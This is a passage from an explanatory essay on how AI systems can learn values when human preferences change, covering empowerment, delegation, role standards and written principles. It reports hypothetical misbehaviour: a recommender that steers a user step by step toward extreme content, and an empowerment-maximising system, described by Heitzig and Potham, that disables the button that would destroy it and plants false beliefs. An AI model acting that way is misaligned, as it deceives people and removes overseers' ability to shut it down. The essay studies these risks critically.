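Such a ranking would help value learning. A system could compare two lives without deciding which version of the person has authority, by checking whether the person would approve of every step on some route from one life to the other. The ranking could also help a designer judge influence. Von Weizsäcker proposes that advertising might be illegitimate if it keeps people settled in a worse position that they would otherwise leave, and the same test could be applied to a recommender.

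Yet a system can choose the steps so that a person approves of each one. Suppose a feed grades its material from 0 to 10 by how extreme it is, and Bob always likes best what is one grade above what he is used to. The further something is from that grade, the less he likes it. At grade 0 he would turn down a jump to grade 3, but he welcomes grade 1, then grade 2, and after ten steps he is at grade 10. His preferences are adaptive and the steps he approves never lead him back to where he started, so a ranking by approved steps puts the most extreme material at the top. A teacher can also lead a pupil from nursery rhymes to Bach through steps the pupil approves, and the ranking would treat both cases the same way.

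### Wanting to want something else

Another candidate for the stable element is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. A smoker who pays for a course to get rid of the craving has one, and so does a person who takes classes to learn to enjoy classical music. Hayashi (2025) models people with layers of such preferences and applies the model to how people invest in their own patience and tastes.

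Meta-preferences sometimes give a value learner what it needs. If a smoker has wanted to quit for ten years but gives in every evening, the wish to quit is a better guide to what help they would welcome than the smoking is. But meta-preferences can change too. Von Weizsäcker points out that economists who rely on them are assuming fixed preferences again, only one level up. Bob doesn't want to become a believer, but if he became one, he might not want to stop. The meta-preferences people report also depend on how the question is worded. A religious person may say no when asked whether they want to doubt their faith, but yes when asked whether they want to know the truth, even though learning the truth might lead them to doubt.

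Idealised preferences are meant to avoid both problems. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed that a powerful AI system should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. In the wording Carroll and colleagues quote, this means what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished they were. "Coherent" refers to where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but the reasoning can also apply to one person at different ages.

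If this idealised standard exists and is unique, it would give even ambitious value learning a fixed target. Ordinary Bob and Bob the believer would reach the same conclusions after enough information and thought, so a feed could change what Bob clicks on without changing the target. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a system could find the target. Nobody can put a person into the ideal state and ask them what they prefer, and the philosopher Roderick Firth thought an ideal observer would have to know and perceive everything. A system would have to guess what the idealised person would prefer, without feedback from that person to correct it.

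The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a deeper objection in her 1995 paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. A person has to take in information in some order, and what they have already learned affects how they respond to the rest. Someone who learned from the inside what it is like to be a monk and then a soldier might judge both lives differently from someone who learned about them in the reverse order. The two cooks are a small example of this, since they had the same experiences but ended up with opposite tastes. Ten experiences can come in more than 3.6 million orders, and none is obviously neutral.

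In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends the worry from the order in which a person learns things to the whole procedure of idealisation. The many ways to idealise a person may lead to different results, and choosing between them takes values, which the procedure was supposed to supply. Carlsmith concludes that people may sometimes have to decide what to value, because there is no further fact to discover.

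### Whether reflection ends in one place

Philosophers call the end point of such reflection "reflective equilibrium". A person reaches it by revising their judgments about particular cases and their general principles in light of each other until the two fit. Critics have long argued that different people, or even the same person, could reach different equilibria. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) tested this with computer simulations.

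In one illustration, a simulated agent begins with three judgments about familiar moral dilemmas: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The agent adopts the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle fits the first and third judgments but contradicts the second, so the agent gives up its judgment about diverting the trolley. Someone else might keep that judgment and look for another principle.

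For the main experiments, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven abstract sentences, with two random starting positions for each set. An agent could accept, reject or ignore each sentence. It then alternately revised its theory and its commitments to raise a score. The score was based 55% on how well the theory and commitments fitted together, 35% on how much a simple theory explained, and 10% on how close the agent stayed to its original commitments.

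Of the 26,000 starting positions, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, meaning one that had the highest possible score and whose theory accounted for every commitment and implied nothing further. In 10,440 of these, or 77%, the agent could reach only one such equilibrium. In the others, the result depended on how the program broke ties between equally good revisions. Among the 2,444 pairs of agents that had different starting positions and a unique equilibrium each, only 648, or 27%, reached the same one.

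Reflection still brought agents closer together. The share of pairs of positions that were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both without contradiction, rose from 7% to 31%. In a second set of experiments, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each. Typically, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and between them they reached only 22 different equilibria. But in every set of arguments, each sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. Freivogel concludes that several outcomes of reflection can be justified, though by no means all.

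These percentages come from random arguments, so they are weak evidence of how often real people would agree. One person at two ages presumably starts from closer positions than two random ones, and in the simulations closer starting positions tended to produce closer results. But the simulated agents considered every candidate theory at once, so the path could matter only when there were ties. People meet arguments one at a time, and the model leaves out the effect of their order, which was Rosati's concern. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model, in which every individual is certain to reach an equilibrium, and also finds it surprisingly hard to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

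If human reflection works at all like this, it can give a value learner a few possible targets instead of one. A system could estimate several conclusions a person might reach and act where those conclusions agree. Where they disagree, a better simulation of the idealised person would only describe the disagreement more exactly, and the system would have to leave the choice to the person as they are now.

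## Methods that rely less on knowing preferences

If reflection could lead a person to several different sets of preferences, a system may have to act for them without knowing which they will reach. Some researchers therefore design systems that need less information about what people want. Such a system might keep a person's options open, hand risky decisions to a human, follow the standards of a job or obey written principles. None of these designs needs a full reward function for the user, but they still depend in other ways on judgments about what people want.

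### Penalties for closing off options

A designer can leave a system's ordinary task unchanged and subtract points for effects that nobody can undo. Suppose a robot carrying boxes across a room could save time by knocking over a vase. One such penalty, relative reachability, compares the states the robot can still reach after an action with those it could have reached if it had done nothing. No later action can restore the vase, so the robot loses points for the shortcut, even though nobody has told it that people like vases. A related penalty, attainable utility preservation, measures changes in the robot's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

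Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that a state can stay reachable even though a person has lost control over it. If only a robot can open someone's front door, the street is still reachable, but the person depends on the robot to get there.

If the state description includes the user's preferences, the penalty also discourages permanent changes to them. But it would penalize learning to read too, because a reader can't become illiterate again. A designer who exempts reading has to decide which changes are good. The penalty can also miss harmful influence. Bob the conspiracy theorist returns to his ordinary outlook whenever his feed does nothing, so his old preferences always remain reachable. The feed therefore incurs little penalty for converting him, even if it never gives him a chance to return.

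### Giving people more power

An assistant can also try to increase what its user is able to do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure of this in 2005 called empowerment, which is how much influence, in bits, a user's actions can have over future states. A user who can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The assistant doesn't need to know which outcome the user wants, so its work stays useful if they change their mind.

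*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Vivek Myers and others, 2024) introduced a version that can handle larger problems. It measures how strongly the person's actual actions affect later states, rather than the most influence the person could have. Most early tests of empowering assistants used simple grid worlds or video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant.

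Their assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. To create training examples, the researchers cut existing programs at random points. A language model estimated the probability of the text that came next, and the researchers kept the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.81, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.32. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

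Eighteen programmers each spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 with an ordinary model that limited the length of its suggestions, without knowing which was which. Of the 18, 78% said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and it interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333.

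The assistant doesn't estimate anyone's goals, but it uses a language model's predictions to determine what is obvious, and those predictions reflect what many other people usually write. It therefore still relies on average behavior to guess which decisions the user doesn't need to make. An unusual programmer might want to do something different where most people wouldn't hesitate. Sessions of 15 minutes are also too short to show whether people who use such an assistant for years become better programmers or gradually adopt its habits.

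Empowering one person can disempower another. Yang and colleagues simulated assistants that moved boxes on a small grid to help a user while a bystander pursued separate goals. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, those that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49% to 96% of layouts, so ignoring the user's goal was not the cause. Rewarding assistants for the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of the affected layouts but made the user less successful. An assistant that counts only the options a user could take up soon could similarly disempower the user's later self.

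### Which options count

More empowerment can even leave a person unable to get anything they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. A robot can connect the person's controls either to the routes to these goals or to seven unrelated switches, which give the person more empowerment but no way to reach any of the goals.

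With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or none at each of three moves, so there are 8³, or 512, possible histories, which is 9 bits. With the useful controls, they can reach one of four goals at one of the three moves, or reach none, so there are 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this by counting goals that the person could achieve. For each goal on a list, the system estimates C, the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. With the setting they suggest, the person's power is

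log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Someone who can achieve any of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If they have only an even chance of achieving each, they have log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits.

This measure also allows for people's mistakes. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. A longer menu lets them pursue more goals but makes mistakes more likely, and their power is highest with 19 options. Because people make mistakes, an assistant that maximises this measure would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order.

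Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. In one simple case, the system usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the system might give people false beliefs about one another when this would help them achieve their goals. They leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when doing so increased people's total power.

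A system with this objective gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, because the objective measures what he could achieve, not how satisfied he is. But the system also has little reason to leave his tastes alone. If a new listener's taste for two radio stations works like the urn, a recommender can push it strongly towards station A by playing A first. The listener could still choose B if they wanted it, so their measured power is still 1 bit.

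Heitzig and Potham's method also needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a model a planner, and they showed that observing behaviour isn't enough to identify it. The method therefore avoids estimating what a person wants but still relies on an assumption about how people act on their goals.

Someone also has to write the list of goals. Suppose it contains 100 kinds of jazz but treats folk as a single kind of music. A listener who can hear all of it has log₂ 101, or 6.66, bits of power. Losing folk reduces that by about 0.01 bits, while losing jazz removes all 6.66. Someone who grew up with folk might have listed 100 kinds of folk and one of jazz, so which options are worth telling apart can depend on a person's history. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system that maximises this kind of power could also game the choice of list.

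Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system gives more weight to goals that the person probably has, and adjusts how quickly it learns and forgets them. This would make the list of goals more relevant to the user, but the system would again have to track changing preferences. *Who's in Charge?* also favours assistants that empower people, yet it suggests that they remember each user's values.

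Users' sense of their own power may be unreliable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users consistently linked their continued use to a feeling of greater agency, but the researchers caution that this feeling may not turn into lasting ability.

### Asking for help before an irreversible step

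Suppose a system faces two unmarked buttons. One earns a point at every step forever, and the other earns nothing forever. The system can learn which is which only by pressing one, and it cannot choose again afterward. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state that permanently destroys value a trap. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees either assume there are no traps or accept falling into them during training.

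Kosoy's system can instead let a human advisor take an action and watch what happens. It requires an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The system keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It acts alone only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might have taken the same action, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

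If the system plans about H steps ahead, its average loss per step relative to the best possible policy shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows only in proportion to H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, which increase quickly with the number of hypotheses, extending the horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million reduces the loss per step from 0.1 to 0.01 and increases the number of delegations from 10 to 100.

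The system can eventually do better than an advisor who seldom chooses the best action, but only because it already knows the reward for each state. Kosoy's guarantee therefore covers uncertainty about how the world works, but not about what the person wants.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that never observes a reward and aims only to do nearly as well as a human mentor, who may be far from perfect. When the system considers an action, it checks whether the mentor has already chosen it in a similar situation, and asks for help if not. The method assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as suitable in similar ones. This assumption lets it handle an unlimited number of situations, whereas Kosoy's proof requires a finite number.

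Over T steps, both the system's total shortfall compared with the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than T. The system therefore gradually becomes self-sufficient, but how gradually depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the bound on the share of steps at which it asks for help is

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

After a million steps, this share is about 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten. With ten dimensions, halving the share takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest giving it an initial set of data so it asks fewer questions.

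The system no longer needs to know the mentor's preferences, but it assumes that the mentor would always give the same answer in the same situation. Suppose the mentor is the woman who orders chicken every Friday, and she becomes a vegetarian after answering "chicken" 50 times. The system may order chicken without asking, because the day, restaurant and menu are all familiar. It also asks at random from time to time, but in the version that Plaut and colleagues spell out, old answers count as much as new ones. She could therefore need to ask for lentils about 50 times before those answers carried as much weight as the ones for chicken. Describing the situation in more detail might help the system detect that she has changed, but each added dimension requires more questions.

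Asking for help is even less reliable if the system has influenced the mentor. If Bob becomes the mentor after his conversion, a system that copies his choices can satisfy the guarantee while showing him conspiracy theories forever. Whether his conversion was a trap depends on whether it is judged by the values he held before it or after it.

Even an advisor with settled preferences can make mistakes. If each delegation to the advisor carried a 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one fatal error in 100 delegations would be 63%. Asking for help is most promising in areas like surgery or flying a spacecraft, where experts exist and everyone agrees on what counts as a disaster.

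### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that individual preferences are the wrong target for alignment. When a person's preferences change or differ between contexts, it is unclear what aligning a system with that person would mean. They propose that a system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A narrow tool would follow criteria for its task, while a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

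An AI's role can supply information that ratings leave out. Bob's feed and Diana's AI trainer face mathematically identical problems, but a trainer's job includes urging a tired client to exercise, while a news feed's job doesn't include converting its readers. A role might also determine which of Alice's instructions to follow. A dietician's assistant could hold her to her plan, and a delivery app could take her latest order. A general assistant might do both jobs, so it would need standards for when they conflict.

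Preferences still matter within a role. A good assistant has to find out which Tuesday appointment suits its user, and modest value learning can help with that. The role's standards limit what the system may do with this information, in particular whether it may change what the user wants.

Such standards may well depend on history at least as much as preferences do. In the experiments with parallel groups, the evidence for path dependence was stronger for what groups settled on than for individual reactions. Those experiments did not cover professional standards, but groups also agree on those standards, and early proposals can influence later ones.

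A widely shared standard may resemble an urn that already holds many balls, so a single user or conversation hardly changes it. Although the standard changes slowly, it is just as path-dependent, because it still depends on early influences, as the urn's contents depend on the early draws.

Some standards probably depend less on historical accidents than others. Many professions that give advice might arrive at a rule against deceiving clients, whatever their history. We have less reason to expect agreement on how affectionate an AI companion should be. Researchers could test this by asking separate groups to draft standards for the same role and comparing the results.

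Slow change protects standards from a system that manipulates one user at a time, but much less from one that influences millions of people in the same direction. Slow change also delays corrections. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes rapidly.

### Recording the reasons behind a choice

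Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which represent both what people care about and the reasons and social norms behind it. A preference ranking can show that someone puts honesty above tact, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible.

Knowing why a person's choice changed can help a system decide what to do next. For example, an assistant that knew the woman had given up chicken because of a report of food poisoning could suggest chicken again if the report proved false.

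The proposal also aims to separate lasting values from fads and addictions. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommender, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. Each step loses more of what the user wanted. A thicker description of friendship would make it harder to mistake compulsive scrolling for connection.

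Edelman and colleagues criticise attempts to repair preferences by removing the effects of ignorance or addiction, because somebody has to decide what counts as full information or as an addiction. Their own approach also needs a theory of which concerns count as values. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher has to know that choices between truth and kindness are relevant. Edelman and colleagues accept this and argue that researchers should state such assumptions openly.

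It is harder to recognise a good change of values. Bob the believer could give reasons for his new outlook, but those reasons may have come from his feed. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish changes that a person would endorse after reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation, but this test doesn't give a single answer if reflection could lead the same person to different conclusions. They say thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations, so there is little evidence that a system can make this distinction in practice.

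### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and train it to follow the text. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text", and their examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI training method. A written rule against flattery stays the same even if users enjoy flattery, whereas a model that learns from their ratings may come to flatter them more.

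The text still needs interpreting. Suppose a developer writes that users may come to depend on an assistant only in ways they would endorse on reflection. To apply this rule to someone who talks to the assistant every night, the model has to predict what that person would think after reflection, rather than rely on their present approval alone. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, some people wanted the AI more while liking it less, so a prediction based on their desire for contact would differ from one based on their ratings.

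A model also learns what words such as "manipulation" mean from text by many people, and the meaning it learns can be wrong for a particular group. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They also argue that vague principles need constant patching as they fail in new situations. If developers write each patch to fit the existing principles, the final version could depend on the order in which problems appear, so the principles themselves may be path-dependent.

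Even so, published principles are easier to challenge than a learned reward function. When a developer revises them, outsiders can compare the versions and object to a change. A reward model can change just as much between training rounds without leaving any text to compare.
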